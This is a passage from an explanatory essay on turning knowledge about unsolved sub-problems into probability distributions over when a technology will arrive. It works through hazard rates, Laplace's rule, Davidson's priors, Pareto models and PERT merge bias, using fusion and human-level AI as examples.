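# Forecasting when a technology with unsolved sub-problems will arrive, and what the uncertainty means for funding it

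## What "only a matter of time" says and what it leaves out

Technology forecasting means estimating whether a technology will come into existence and, if so, when. Some cases are fairly easy. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher who writes on setting priorities under uncertainty, gives the example of providing every child with a laptop, which is hard, but a competent planner could estimate the cost reasonably well. An economical fusion reactor is harder to forecast because nobody knows, even to within a factor of ten, how much work it will take. It depends on solving sub-problems, which are obstacles that no one has yet overcome. A technology's arrival date is the date it first meets a stated test, such as a fusion plant selling power to a grid.

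Anyone considering funding the work therefore has to ask how to turn what people know about the sub-problems into a probability distribution over arrival dates, and how the width of that distribution should change the case for funding this work rather than something else.

In public discussion, people often skip both by saying that a breakthrough is "only a matter of time". LanGeek's online dictionary entry, *be only a matter of time*, defines the idiom as meaning that something will certainly happen, though the timing may be uncertain. People talk about real technologies this way. Blum (2025), in *Nuclear fusion, the ‘holy grail’ of power, was always 30 years away*, reported that many more scientists and business analysts now think of fusion power as a matter of when, not if, and added that the proposed timelines are still too optimistic.

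As a statement of probability, the phrase "only a matter of time" means that the chance of eventual arrival is close to 1. It sets no limit on the wait, which could be 5 years or 500. In October 1903, an American newspaper's editorial writer conceded that people might one day build a working flying machine, but guessed that it would take between one and ten million years. The Wright brothers flew 69 days later, so the writer was right about eventual arrival but wrong about the timing.

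### Possible, pursued, and when

The phrase "only a matter of time" conflates three questions: whether the technology is possible, whether anyone will develop it to completion, and when it would then arrive.

In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) gives what is probably the most careful version of the optimistic view. His "Technological Completion Conjecture" holds that unless scientific and technological development effectively ceases, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. "Possible" here means consistent with physical law and with the materials that exist. Researchers can sometimes establish whether a technology is possible before anyone can build it, by calculating or simulating its behaviour, though Bostrom concedes that this won't always give a clear answer.

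Bostrom sees two ways the conjecture could be false even for a possible technology. The technology might be so difficult that an indefinitely long effort would never reach it. Or people might be able to develop it but never do so, even though other research continues. The conjecture doesn't apply if research in general stops. Bostrom doubts that neglect would last forever, because instruments and understanding keep improving until a tiny effort is enough to finish what earlier generations ignored. This seems plausible for a technology closely related to other research. It is less convincing for one that needs an expensive prototype, since general progress makes a power plant easier to design, but someone still has to pay to build it. The conjecture also concerns capabilities rather than particular machines. If another source supplied all the cheap, clean power expected from fusion, a commercial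 fusion plant might never be built, and the conjecture would still hold.

Whether anyone will finish the work depends on norms, laws and incentives, and people sometimes choose not to pursue valuable technologies. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, which draws on case studies by Jeffrey Heninger, describes three examples. Geoengineering to limit global warming could bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year at a cost of $1 billion to $10 billion, but opposition from climate scientists and activists has largely blocked the research. Safety oversight made nuclear plants in the United States ten times as expensive to build. Human challenge trials, in which doctors deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine, might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month, but the first such covid trial took place only after several vaccines had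 been approved through the usual process.

These cases are weaker evidence that a technology will never arrive than they first seem. AI Impacts admits that it is unclear who could have captured the benefits, so the temptation may have been smaller than the totals suggest. None of the three is a permanent refusal either. Nuclear plants exist, a covid challenge trial eventually happened, and the number of papers on geoengineering grew more than twentyfold in the two years after the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on researching it. Resistance of this sort mostly moves probability towards later dates. The delay can be long, as with nuclear power, where fewer plants meant fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply, and high costs in turn discouraged new plants.

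The chance that a technology arrives by a given year is the product of the answers to the three questions: the chance that it is possible, the chance that someone carries it through if it is, and the chance that they finish by that year if they do. A forecaster who gives 90% to the technology being possible and 90% to someone carrying it through can give at most 81% to its arrival by any year.

### The test and the curve

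A forecast date means little unless the forecaster says what is supposed to happen by then. EPRS (2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, lists several conditions for usable fusion energy, including getting more energy out of the reaction than it took to start it and converting that energy into a useful form such as electricity. In late 2022 a laboratory in California got more energy from a fusion reaction than its lasers had put into the fuel. An energy analyst Blum interviewed thought fusion might reach the grid within a decade, but would supply a notable share of the grid's power only around 2050 or later. A forecaster could reasonably call any of these three events "the arrival of fusion", though the first and last are almost thirty years apart.

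*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) discusses a 2023 survey that asked AI researchers about two milestones. The median answer was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which requires businesses to put the machines to work. Some of the 69-year gap may come from the wording of the questions rather than from views about how slowly businesses adopt technology, because rewording a question about a single milestone can move the answers by ten to fifteen years. Even a shared definition doesn't produce agreement, since Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training and the same data still reach very different dates. But without a stated test for whether the technology has arrived, nobody can tell whether forecasters disagree about the date or are predicting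 different things.

A good test is one an outsider could check, such as whether a fusion plant has sold electricity to a public grid for thirty days running. But a single heavily subsidised plant would pass this test without changing anyone's electricity bill, so a funder who cares about bills needs either a different test or a second forecast of how long the technology would take to spread.

Once the test is fixed, the forecast is a cumulative curve showing, for each future year, the probability that the technology has passed the test by then. The curve starts at zero, never falls, and levels off at the probability that the technology ever arrives. "Only a matter of time" is a claim about that final probability, but a planner mostly needs to know how the probability rises over the years.

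### A worked example: 5% a year

The simplest such curve comes from a constant hazard rate. The hazard rate is the chance that the technology arrives in the next year, given that it has not arrived yet. Suppose this is 5% now and stays at 5% for good, as if someone rolled a twenty-sided die every year and the technology arrived on the first 20. The chance of arrival within $t$ years is then

$$F(t) = 1 - e^{-0.05t}$$

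(This formula applies the 5% continuously through the year. Counting in whole years, with $1 - 0.95^t$, shifts the results below by little more than a year at most.)

The mean, median and mode of this curve give different dates. The mean is the average wait over all possible outcomes, here 1/0.05, or 20 years. The median, the point at which the chance of arrival reaches 50%, comes after about 14 years. The mean is later because arrival can't come earlier than today but can come very late, and the late cases raise the average. As a result, the technology has a 63% chance of arriving before the mean date. The mode, the single most likely year, is the first, since arrival in any later year requires failure in all the years before it. A forecaster who reported only the mode would predict arrival next year, with a 95% chance of being wrong.

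None of these conveys how uncertain the date is. The spread, the range from the 10th to the 90th percentile, does. The chance of arrival reaches 10% by about year 2 and 90% only by year 46, so the spread is 44 years. A road tunnel that engineers expect to open in 14 years, give or take two, has the same median as the technology. But a fund that must close in year 20 can more or less count on the tunnel, while it has a 37% chance of closing before the technology arrives.

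Under the same formula, "only a matter of time" can describe technologies with very different expected waits. A hazard of 20% a year gives a mean wait of 5 years, and a hazard of 0.2% a year gives 500. The probability of arrival eventually approaches 1 in both cases, so the phrase fits both technologies, but the chance of arrival within fifty years is practically 100% for the first and about 10% for the second.

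A constant hazard is a convenient starting assumption but rarely a realistic one. When several sub-problems are unsolved, the chance of arrival in the next twelve months may be close to zero, and it rises only as researchers solve them. Cotton-Barratt similarly argues that although we may have little idea how hard fusion is, we can be confident that spending another hundred dollars on it today won't finish the job today.

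### Leaving room for "never"

The curve above also wrongly makes eventual arrival certain. Cotton-Barratt raises the same objection to a different distribution, often proposed for problems of unknown difficulty, because it implies that the problem is solvable and some problems will turn out to be impossible. We can fix this by reserving some probability for "never". If we reserve 20%, and the hazard is still 5% a year provided the technology will eventually arrive, the curve becomes $0.8(1 - e^{-0.05t})$.

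| | Certain to arrive eventually | 20% chance of "never" |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance reached | year 2.1 | year 2.7 |
| Median (50% chance reached) | year 13.9 | year 19.6 |
| 90% chance reached | year 46.1 | at no date |
| Mean wait | 20 years | does not exist |
| Chance of arrival within 10 years | 39% | 31% |
| Chance of arrival within 50 years | 92% | 73% |

Adding a 20% chance of "never" hardly changes the early part of the curve and moves the median about six years later. The late part changes completely. The curve levels off at 80%, so it never reaches 90% and the spread has no upper end. If the chance of "never" were 50% or more, there would be no median either. The mean is undefined because an average needs a number of years for every case, and "never" has none. Substituting a large number doesn't help, because the result depends on the number chosen. Counting "never" as 1,000 years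 gives a mean of 216 years, and counting it as 3,000 gives 616. A forecaster can still report a mean of 20 years *if the technology arrives*, together with the 20% chance that it doesn't.

Years of failure also become evidence about whether the technology will ever arrive. If it has still not arrived after 20 years, the probability of "never" has risen from 20% to about 40%, and the overall hazard has fallen from 4% a year to about 3%. In general, the technology is certain to arrive eventually if the hazard, added up over all future years, grows without limit. If the total stays finite, some chance of "never" remains (in this example the total is 1.6, and $e^{-1.6}$ is 0.2). So a person who calls something "only a matter of time" is assuming that the yearly chance of success won't fade too fast, even in the far future. It could easily do so if the field's backers gradually lose confidence.

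Surveys don't always treat "never" this carefully. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) asked experts in 2012 and 2013 for the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of a machine able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Respondents could pick any year up to 5000 or tick a box marked "never". Of the 170 who took part, 2 ticked it at the 10% mark, 7 at the 50% mark and 28 at the 90% mark. Those 28, about one respondent in six, were giving more than a 10% chance that such a machine would never arrive. Müller and Bostrom left the "never" answers out of their averages. This has little effect on the median at the 50% mark, which was 2040. (The mean was 2081, because a few people chose very distant years.) At the 90% mark the published median is 2075. Including the 28 could only move it later, and would leave the mean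 undefined.

An older poll had the opposite fault. At a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, organisers asked when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and 50 of the 123 people who answered chose "never". Each person could give only one answer, so someone who thought "never" was 60% likely was counted the same as someone who was sure of it, and someone who put it at 30% had no way to say so.

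The reason for the 20% chance that the technology never arrives also matters to a funder. If the technology may conflict with physical law, no amount of funding will lower that chance, although a cheap study might show whether the conflict is real. If everyone working on it could give up, steady funding directly reduces that risk, so part of what the funder pays for is a higher chance that the technology arrives at all.

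## Estimating the date from how long people have already tried

The 5% hazard rate in the worked example was an assumption. For a technology with unsolved sub-problems, the only firm number a forecaster has is often how long people have worked on it without success. Turchi (2022), in *Fusion power's future*, a letter to *Physics Today*, recalls sixty years of promises about fusion. After one decade of research, people expected to need one more decade to build a reactor. After two decades they expected to need two more, and after three, three more. By 2022 a commercial reactor could be more than half a century off. Turchi explains this pattern by saying that the problem has no time scale except the time already spent on it.

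Probability theory leads to nearly the same rule, because a long failure is evidence that a problem is hard. Suppose half of all research problems have a 20% chance of being solved each year and half have a 1% chance, and nobody can tell the two kinds apart. A new problem then has a 10.5% chance of being solved in its first year. Ten years later, researchers will have solved most of the easy ones, so a problem that is still open is 89% likely to be hard, and its chance of being solved in the next year is only about 3%. The estimate falls because the forecaster has learned more about the problem, even though its difficulty hasn't changed.

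### Laplace's rule of succession

Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, for someone who knows only that it has risen every day so far. He treated each day as a trial with a constant but unknown chance of success, and initially considered every value of that chance between 0 and 1 equally likely. After $S$ successes in $T$ trials, the chance that the next trial succeeds is then $(S+1)/(T+2)$, which is the fraction of successes after adding one extra success and one extra failure to the record.

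For a technology that has failed to arrive in $n$ years, the chance for the next year is therefore $1/(n+2)$. The chance that it arrives at some point in the next $m$ years is

$$\frac{m}{n+m+1}$$

*Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (Davidson, 2021) applied this method to human-level AI, meaning programs that can do virtually any mental task as well as any person and at no greater cost. AI research is usually dated from a 1956 meeting at Dartmouth College, so by 2020 it had gone 64 years without success. The chance of success in the following 16 years, through 2036, is then 16/81, or about 20%.

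Davidson gave this calculation mainly to show what is wrong with it. Applied at the time of Dartmouth, before any failures, the rule gives a 50% chance of building human-level AI within a year and a 91% chance within ten. Ambitious research projects hardly ever succeed in their first year. That initial optimism still raises the 20% estimate somewhat, even after 64 years of failure.

The rule also gives different answers depending on how finely the forecaster divides up time. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, imagine two seismologists who have watched a region for ten years without seeing an earthquake. One counts the decade as a single trial and gets a 33% chance of an earthquake in the next decade. The other counts ten yearly trials and gets 48%. Sevilla and Erdil's solution is to let the trials become infinitely short. After $T$ years without success,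 the chance of success in the next $t$ years is then

$$1-\left(1+\frac{t}{T}\right)^{-1}=\frac{t}{T+t}$$

The formula gives 50% when $t$ equals $T$, so after 30 years of failure the median wait is another 30 years, as in Turchi's letter. For human-level AI it gives 16/80, which is 20% again, so the choice of yearly trials wasn't what made the original figure too high. Sevilla and Erdil warn that their version is still too aggressive when people have only been trying for a short time and there is good reason to expect a long wait. For example, it gives a one-year-old project an even chance of finishing in its second year.

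The astrophysicist Richard Gott arrived at the same formula by assuming that we don't observe things at a special moment in their lifetimes. Caves, in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, argues that Gott's rule lacks the universal predictive power Gott claimed for it, and *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008) explains why. If you know only that something is in progress, you can assume you are equally likely to be observing it at any point in its lifetime. Once you also know its age, the forecast depends on how common each total duration is among things of that kind. A fusion forecaster knows the age, so they need some idea of how long such projects usually take.

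### Davidson's repair

Davidson's own method keeps Laplace's structure but lets the forecaster choose four things that Laplace's rule fixes: the chance of success on the first trial, how fast failures should lower that chance, when the trials began, and what counts as a trial. If the first-trial probability is $1/N$, then after $n$ failures the chance that the next trial succeeds is

$$\frac{1}{N+n/v}$$

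Here $v$ is the number of "virtual successes", a measure of how firmly the forecaster holds the initial estimate. Laplace's rule is the case where $N$ is 2 and $v$ is 1. If we keep $v$ at 1 but leave $N$ free, the chance of success in the next $m$ trials is $m/(N+n+m-1)$.

Davidson's central choice for $N$ was 300. With 64 failed years up to 2020, the chance of human-level AI between 2021 and 2036 is

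$$\frac{16}{300+64+16-1}=\frac{16}{379}\approx 4.2\%$$

The 64 years of failure have very little effect on this calculation. They lower the yearly chance from 1/300 to 1/364, whereas under Laplace's rule they lower it from 1/2 to 1/66. The forecast depends almost entirely on the first-trial probability. Setting this at 1/100 gives a forecast of 8.9%, and setting it at 1/1000 gives 1.5%.

The number of virtual successes matters less. Suppose the first-trial probability is 1/100 and fifty years pass without success. The yearly chance falls to 1/150 with one virtual success, to 1/600 with a tenth of one, and only to 1/105 with ten. Davidson found the last two changes unreasonable and preferred values between 0.5 and 1. At a first-trial probability of 1/300, varying the number within that range changes the forecast only from 3.6% to 4.2%.

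A very early start date can change the forecast a great deal. Starting the count in 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have been trying to automate their work since then, would cut the forecast to 0.2%, but only if a year in the Bronze Age counts as much as a year in the twentieth century. When Davidson weighted earlier years by the pace of technological progress, the seven thousand years before 1956 counted for only about 139 modern years, and the forecast went back up to about 3%.

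Davidson also tried defining a trial as a 1% increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI instead of a year, which gave a central estimate of 8%, and as a 1% increase in the most computing power used to develop one system, which gave 15%. Both quantities were growing quickly, so many such trials would fit into 16 years. Davidson then averaged over the different versions, assigned a 10% probability to human-level AI being impossible, and reduced the weight of any version that made success by 2020 likely. This gave an 8% chance of human-level AI by 2036, and other plausible inputs gave between 1% and 18%.

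When a forecaster allows for the chance that the technology is impossible, a more optimistic starting assumption can produce a lower forecast. If the forecaster starts with a 20% chance of impossibility and a first-trial probability of 1/10, 64 years of failure raise the chance of impossibility to 67%, and the chance of arrival by 2036 is 5.9%. Starting with a first-trial probability of 1/100 instead gives 6.3%. The higher first-trial probability makes a long run of failure less likely if the technology is possible, so the failure is stronger evidence that it is impossible.

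These estimates are now out of date. After a mathematician working with an AI model proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026) left open whether superintelligence was already very close or whether such ability would fail to carry over to less abstract work. That debate depends on evidence about how close AI is and how fast it is improving, which Davidson had deliberately excluded.

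### Choosing the reference class

A forecaster can get a first-trial probability from a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to the present one to supply a starting probability. If a share $q$ of the cases succeeded within $k$ years, then with one virtual success

$$N=1+k\,\frac{1-q}{q}$$

For example, if a quarter of comparable problems took less than 20 years, $N$ is 61.

Davidson used four classes for human-level AI and considered the most relevant to be ambitious technologies that an established scientific field is openly trying to build. Eleven such achievements took a median of 75 years, but the list contained only successes. Davidson therefore conservatively assumed a 25% chance within 100 years, which gives the central figure of about 1/300. An optimistic assumption of 50% within 50 years gives about 1/50. A second class, technologies that transformed work and society,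 has perhaps two members in history and suggested a ceiling of 1/130.

Davidson checked the method against another class, transformative technologies. Scientists were trying to build perhaps ten of these in 2020, and a high first-trial probability for each would imply that such technologies arrive far more often than they do. Davidson took this to suggest a ceiling of 1/100 on that probability, though without much confidence in the exact number.

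The last class, mathematical conjectures, has the best data but is probably the least like building a machine. *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* (Bergal, 2020) reports how long conjectures listed on Wikipedia stayed open. A constant hazard rate with a half-life of 117 years fits the data closely, which means an open conjecture has about a 1/170 chance of being solved each year. The estimate includes conjectures that are still unsolved, because averaging only the solved ones would leave out the longest waits.

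Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, studied 144 conjectures, 60 settled and 84 open, and estimated that an open conjecture has about a 1% chance of being settled each year. They also estimated a 41% chance that someone would settle the "P versus NP" problem by 2024. This problem asks whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. But 41% is almost exactly what a 1% annual chance gives over the whole 53 years from 1971, when the problem was posed. By 2012, 41 of those years had already passed without a solution, and the same annual chance gives only 11% for the remaining 12.

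A constant hazard is awkward for any method based on elapsed time, because it implies that a conjecture's age tells us nothing about how soon someone will settle it. The methods disagree most about very young and very old problems:

| Years open so far | Chance of solution in the next 10 years: Sevilla and Erdil's formula | Davidson's formula, starting at 1/170 | Constant hazard, half-life 117 years |
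|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 67% | 5% | 6% |
| 50 | 17% | 4% | 6% |
| 150 | 6% | 3% | 6% |
| 500 | 2% | 1% | 6% |

The 67% figure for a five-year-old conjecture is clearly wrong for problems of this kind, and Davidson's formula avoids it. The data are less decisive about old problems, because the likely biases would all hide a hazard that falls with age. Lists of famous conjectures omit many that were settled within a few years, which makes the early hazard look too low. People may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if someone solved it, which makes the late hazard look too high. There are also more mathematicians now, so an old problem gets more work each year than it once did, which could offset a falling chance per unit of work. Hisano and Sornette tried three other distributions and could not reliably distinguish them from a constant hazard with their data.

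### When the order of magnitude is unknown

Cotton-Barratt's approach measures effort instead of years, and effort could be money, researcher-years or computing power. It assumes that a problem has a fixed difficulty, meaning the total effort needed to solve it, and that nobody knows this amount in advance. Cotton-Barratt focuses on cases of deep ignorance, where no tenfold range of difficulty deserves more than about 30% of the probability.

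Someone this ignorant has little reason to think that a problem will take between $1 billion and $2 billion rather than between $100 billion and $200 billion. The simplest distribution that respects this is log-uniform, which gives every doubling of difficulty the same probability between a lower bound $x$ and an upper bound $y$. The chance of success by the time total effort reaches $z$ is

$$\frac{\log(z/x)}{\log(y/x)}$$

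Doubling $z$ adds $\log 2$ to the numerator whatever its starting value, so every doubling of effort adds the same probability. Suppose the bounds are $1 billion and $1,024 billion. Each of the ten doublings between them adds 10 percentage points, but the first costs $1 billion and the last costs $512 billion. A tenfold range gets 33%, close to Cotton-Barratt's threshold.

Failure changes these numbers. If funders have spent $32 billion without success, five of the ten doublings are ruled out and the remaining five are worth 20% each. The chance that the next unit of effort succeeds is now

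$$\frac{1}{z\ln(y/z)}$$

which here is about 0.9% for the next billion dollars. Just before the upper bound, success becomes certain, because the forecaster assumed at the outset that the problem could not be harder than that.

Davidson tried a distribution of this kind for human-level AI, measuring effort in computing power. The lower bound was $10^{21}$ operations, roughly what a human brain does in two weeks, and the upper bound was $10^{41}$, an estimate of all the computation nervous systems did during evolution. Davidson reserved 20% for the chance that even the upper bound would not be enough, which left 4% for each of the twenty factors of ten between the bounds. The largest system of 2020 had already covered 2.7 of these factors without success, which raised the rest to about 4.5% each. If computing became a hundred times cheaper by 2036 and developers spent $100 million on the largest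 system, they would cover another 3.3 factors and have a 15% chance of success. Spending $100 billion would raise the chance to 29%. The calendar-year calculation gave 4.2% from the same history of failure, so the choice of model and of what to count can matter more than the failure itself.

A forecaster who doesn't want to name an upper bound can use a Pareto distribution. After effort $z$ without success, the chance of success from an additional amount $t$ is

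$$1-\left(\frac{z}{z+t}\right)^{\alpha}$$

The shape parameter $\alpha$ controls how quickly the chance of continued failure shrinks. Each doubling of effort has the same chance of success no matter how many have already failed. With $\alpha=1$ that chance is 50%, and if we measure effort in years, this is Sevilla and Erdil's formula. In *Predicting AGI*, Fallenstein and Mennen (2013) proposed a Pareto distribution for when AI researchers would have a clear path to human-level AI, and justified it partly by Laplace's rule with an unknown hazard rate.

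What value $\alpha$ should take is hard to say. The appendix to *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024) proves that if the expected remaining life of something is proportional to its age, its lifetime must follow a power law of this kind. So the pattern in Turchi's letter fixes $\alpha$, but only after we decide what "$N$ years away" meant. If it meant the median wait, $\alpha$ is 1. If it meant the average wait, $\alpha$ is 2. For fusion, with about 70 years of research so far and years standing in for effort, the two readings give very different forecasts:

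| | "70 years away" is the median ($\alpha=1$) | "70 years away" is the mean ($\alpha=2$) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance reached | year 8 | year 4 |
| Median | year 70 | year 29 |
| 90% chance reached | year 630 | year 151 |
| Mean wait | infinite | 70 years |
| Chance within 20 years | 22% | 40% |

The spread is about 620 years in one case and about 150 in the other. Cotton-Barratt thinks most people will find the ends of a log-uniform range easier to guess than $\alpha$, since the ends are amounts of effort they can picture.

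### Testing the methods

Sempere (2023), in *Measure is unceasing*, set up a test of Laplace's rule on 206 open conjectures, using only the age of each. The rule predicted that mathematicians would settle 6 to 16 of them within three years and 11 to 24 within five, with 90% confidence in each range. Sempere promised to be more sceptical of the rule in general if the count fell outside the 99% range.

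A run of AI solutions that Sempere could not have planned for now complicates the five-year count. According to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*, the Riemann hypothesis was the latest of hundreds of long-standing problems solved with AI since September 2026. It had been open for 167 years, so Laplace's rule and the constant hazard from the conjecture data both gave it about a 0.6% chance of being proved in 2026. Forecasters with much more information also missed it. Zvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky pointing out that, only a week before the proof came, forecasters still expected it in 2035. One event with a probability of 0.6% could be luck, but hundreds of solutions in three months suggest that the hazard rate itself has risen. A forecast that counts each calendar year as one equal trial can't account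 for that rise.

Elapsed time also leaves out visible progress. Turchi notes that people joked that electric rocket engines, like fusion, were always 30 years away, and hundreds of spacecraft now use them. Engineers could build and test new versions of these engines quickly, so they could measure progress directly. Fusion experiments have mostly been too large and expensive to repeat that quickly. A forecaster who can measure progress from such tests should usually trust that measure over elapsed time.

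These estimates are least reliable when the remaining work has a known minimum. Under the Pareto distribution and Davidson's single-problem model, the most likely year of arrival is always the next one. With $\alpha=1$, fusion has a 12.5% chance of arriving within ten years. But if the missing design still has to be found and a plant would then take at least ten years to build, that chance is zero. Cotton-Barratt makes the same point about a problem that combines a part of unknown difficulty with a predictable part requiring 1,000 units of effort, since the total can't be less than 1,000. The work can also have a known maximum. If a slow but reliable method would take 100,000 units, much of the probability belongs close to that figure, because the only uncertainty is whether someone finds a quicker way first.

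A forecaster can account for a known minimum by applying the formula only to the part whose difficulty is unknown, and then adding the minimum. For fusion with ten years of construction, this moves the median from 70 years to 80, a small change given the uncertainty, but it lowers the chance of arrival within twenty years from 22% to 12.5%. MIRI's *New Paper*, the research institute's announcement of Fallenstein and Mennen's work, quotes their conclusion that a Pareto distribution should make us put much more emphasis on short-term strategies than a less skewed distribution with the same median would. That argument depends on the probability of arrival in the early years, which a known minimum removes.

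## Combining sub-problems into one distribution

A forecast from elapsed time treats the technology as one problem, with at most a known minimum building time added at the end. But people can often name several sub-problems and have some idea of how hard each one looks. A forecaster can then give each sub-problem its own distribution and combine the distributions using a rule that depends on how the sub-problems fit together.

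### Sequence, parallel and alternatives

Some sub-problems come in sequence. Work on one can't start until researchers have solved another, so the waits add. If engineers could test the walls of a fusion plant only inside a working experimental reactor, the wait for a proven wall would be the wait for the reactor plus the time the tests take.

Other sub-problems can be solved in parallel, though the technology needs solutions to all of them. A fusion plant that burns tritium, a rare form of hydrogen, needs walls that survive years of radiation and a way to make more tritium. Different teams can work on these problems at the same time, but the plant won't be ready until the slower team finishes.

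Sub-problems can also be alternatives, in which case the technology arrives when the first one is solved. For example, some fusion researchers confine the fuel with magnets and others compress it with lasers, and a plant needs only one of these methods to work.

Let $F_1(t)$, $F_2(t)$ and $F_3(t)$ be the chances that researchers solve each of three sub-problems within $t$ years. If the three are independent, the chance of having solved all of them is the product

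$$F_1(t)\,F_2(t)\,F_3(t)$$

and the chance of having solved at least one is

$$1-(1-F_1(t))(1-F_2(t))(1-F_3(t))$$

For a sequence there is usually no formula this short, but the mean of the total is always the sum of the separate means.

Suppose each sub-problem has the constant 5% hazard rate of the earlier worked example, so that each would take 20 years on average by itself. The structure alone then makes an enormous difference:

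| | One sub-problem | Three in sequence | Three in parallel, all needed | Three alternatives, any one enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean wait | 20 years | 60 years | 36.7 years | 6.7 years |
| 10% chance reached | year 2 | year 22 | year 12 | year 0.7 |
| Median | year 14 | year 53 | year 32 | year 5 |
| 90% chance reached | year 46 | year 106 | year 67 | year 15 |
| Chance of completion by year 20 | 63% | 8% | 25% | 95% |

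The mean of 36.7 years is the sum of three waits. While all three sub-problems are open, their hazards add up to 15% a year, so the first solution takes 6.7 years on average. The second takes another 10 years on average, and the third another 20. More than half of the expected delay comes from waiting for the last sub-problem, even though all three are equally hard.

Splitting the technology into sub-problems also removes an odd feature of the single-problem models, in which next year is the most likely year of arrival. With three parallel sub-problems, the chance of finishing all of them in the first year is about 1 in 8,600, and the most likely year of arrival is around year 22. With three sub-problems solved in sequence, it is around year 40. In both cases the hazard rate starts near zero and climbs towards 5% as researchers solve the sub-problems, because eventually only one is left.

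The same rules apply to the chance of "never". If each sub-problem has a 10% chance of being impossible, independently of the others, a technology that needs all three solved has a 73% chance of ever arriving. If solving any one of them is enough, the chance is 99.9%.

### PERT and merge bias

Project planners encountered the arithmetic of parallel steps in the 1950s. The US Navy was developing Polaris, a submarine-launched nuclear missile, and wanted a way to track thousands of interdependent tasks. This led to PERT, the Program Evaluation and Review Technique. The U.S. Navy Special Projects Office's *Program Evaluation Research Task, Summary Report, Phase 1* (1958) described it in detail, and *Application of a Technique for Research and Development Program Evaluation* (Malcolm, Roseboom and colleagues, 1959) then introduced it in a journal.

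PERT asks an engineer for three estimates of how long each task will take: an optimistic time $a$, a most likely time $m$ and a pessimistic time $b$. It sets the expected time at

$$\frac{a+4m+b}{6}$$

and the standard deviation, a measure of how far the time typically falls from its average, at $(b-a)/6$. The planner draws a network showing which tasks must precede which, adds up the expected times along every path through it, and picks the longest. This is the "critical path", and PERT takes its length as the expected length of the project.

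The pessimistic time was one that a task would exceed about once in a hundred similar cases, barring "acts of God". The Special Projects Office counted a research project's failure as an act of God if every expert had expected it to succeed, so the estimate left out such failures. That is a serious omission when forecasting an unsolved sub-problem. The office also mentioned the alternative of asking for a probability of success and the time the task would take if it succeeded.

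PERT's date is too early even when the estimates for every task are perfect. Where several paths meet, the project has to wait for the slowest, which is often not the path that is longest on average. Planners call the extra delay merge bias. Ballesteros-Pérez (2017), in *M-PERT. A manual project duration estimation technique for teaching scheduling basics*, explains it with dice. If each task takes as many days as a die shows, one task takes 3.5 days on average and two in sequence take 7. Two in parallel take as long as the higher of two dice, which averages about 4.5 days rather than 3.5.

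The Special Projects Office knew about this from the start. If two parallel tasks each take a year on average, with a standard deviation of one month, finishing both takes about 12.5 months on average, but PERT gives 12. The office guessed very roughly that its dates might be a couple of months too early. It kept the shortcut because a single critical path was useful to managers and the correct calculation looked too slow for the computers of the day.

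In 1962 the mathematician Ray Fulkerson, then at the RAND Corporation, pointed out that this error is always an underestimate. Möhring (2012) gives a short proof in *D. Ray Fulkerson and Project Scheduling*. However the tasks turn out, the longest path is at least as long as the path PERT picked in advance, so its average length is at least as great. The two averages are equal only if PERT's path is certain to be the longest. The error can grow without limit as the number of tasks or the uncertainty about them increases. Suppose several independent jobs run in parallel, and each is equally likely to take any time between zero and two years. PERT predicts one year however many jobs there are. With eight jobs, the chance of finishing all of them within a year is 1 in 256, and the average wait is nearly 1.8 years.

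The bias is small when one path is clearly the longest, and it grows as more paths come close to it in length. Van Slyke (1963), in *Monte Carlo Methods and the PERT Problem*, measured the bias by simulating each network 10,000 times. When a path averaging 10 units of time ran beside one averaging 8, the mean completion time was 10.04. When both averaged 10, it was about 10.55, and with ten such paths it was 11.65.

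PERT's error also grows with the uncertainty about each task. For one small project network, PERT predicted 66 units and the simulation gave 67, a difference few managers would care about. Van Slyke then made the optimistic and pessimistic extremes more likely. In the most spread-out version, where every time in a task's range was equally likely, PERT predicted 72 and the simulation gave 77.6.

Other early work reached similar conclusions. *An Analytical Study of the PERT Assumptions* examined the size and direction of the method's errors. According to Ballesteros-Pérez, the US Air Force commissioned the research because PERT's forecasts kept going wrong, and the study found them too optimistic unless one path was clearly dominant. *On the Expected Duration of PERT Type Networks* offered two improved estimates, but both were still too early. *Bias in Pert Project Completion Time Calculations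 for a Real Network* describes a case in which PERT led a manager to think the chances of finishing on time were very good when they were very poor. According to the paper, the bias is considerable in networks whose parallel paths have similar average durations and large variances.

Unsolved sub-problems often meet both conditions. Their waits are very uncertain, and there may be no good reason to expect any one of them to take much longer than the others. A planner who applied PERT's shortcut to the three parallel sub-problems above would predict 20 years, but the true mean is almost 37. The shortcut overestimates the wait when the sub-problems are alternatives and only one needs to be solved. For three alternative routes that each average 20 years, it predicts 20 years, but the mean time until the fastest succeeds is under 7.

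Merging also changes the spread, which can narrow in an ordinary project but widen when the sub-problems are unsolved. In Van Slyke's simulations, the variance of the completion time fell by more than half as the number of parallel paths rose from one to ten, because very long delays were rare for any single task. A sub-problem with a constant hazard can easily take several times its average time. Requiring solutions to three of them instead of one moves the median from year 14 to year 32 and widens the spread from 44 years to 55.

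### The chance of meeting a deadline

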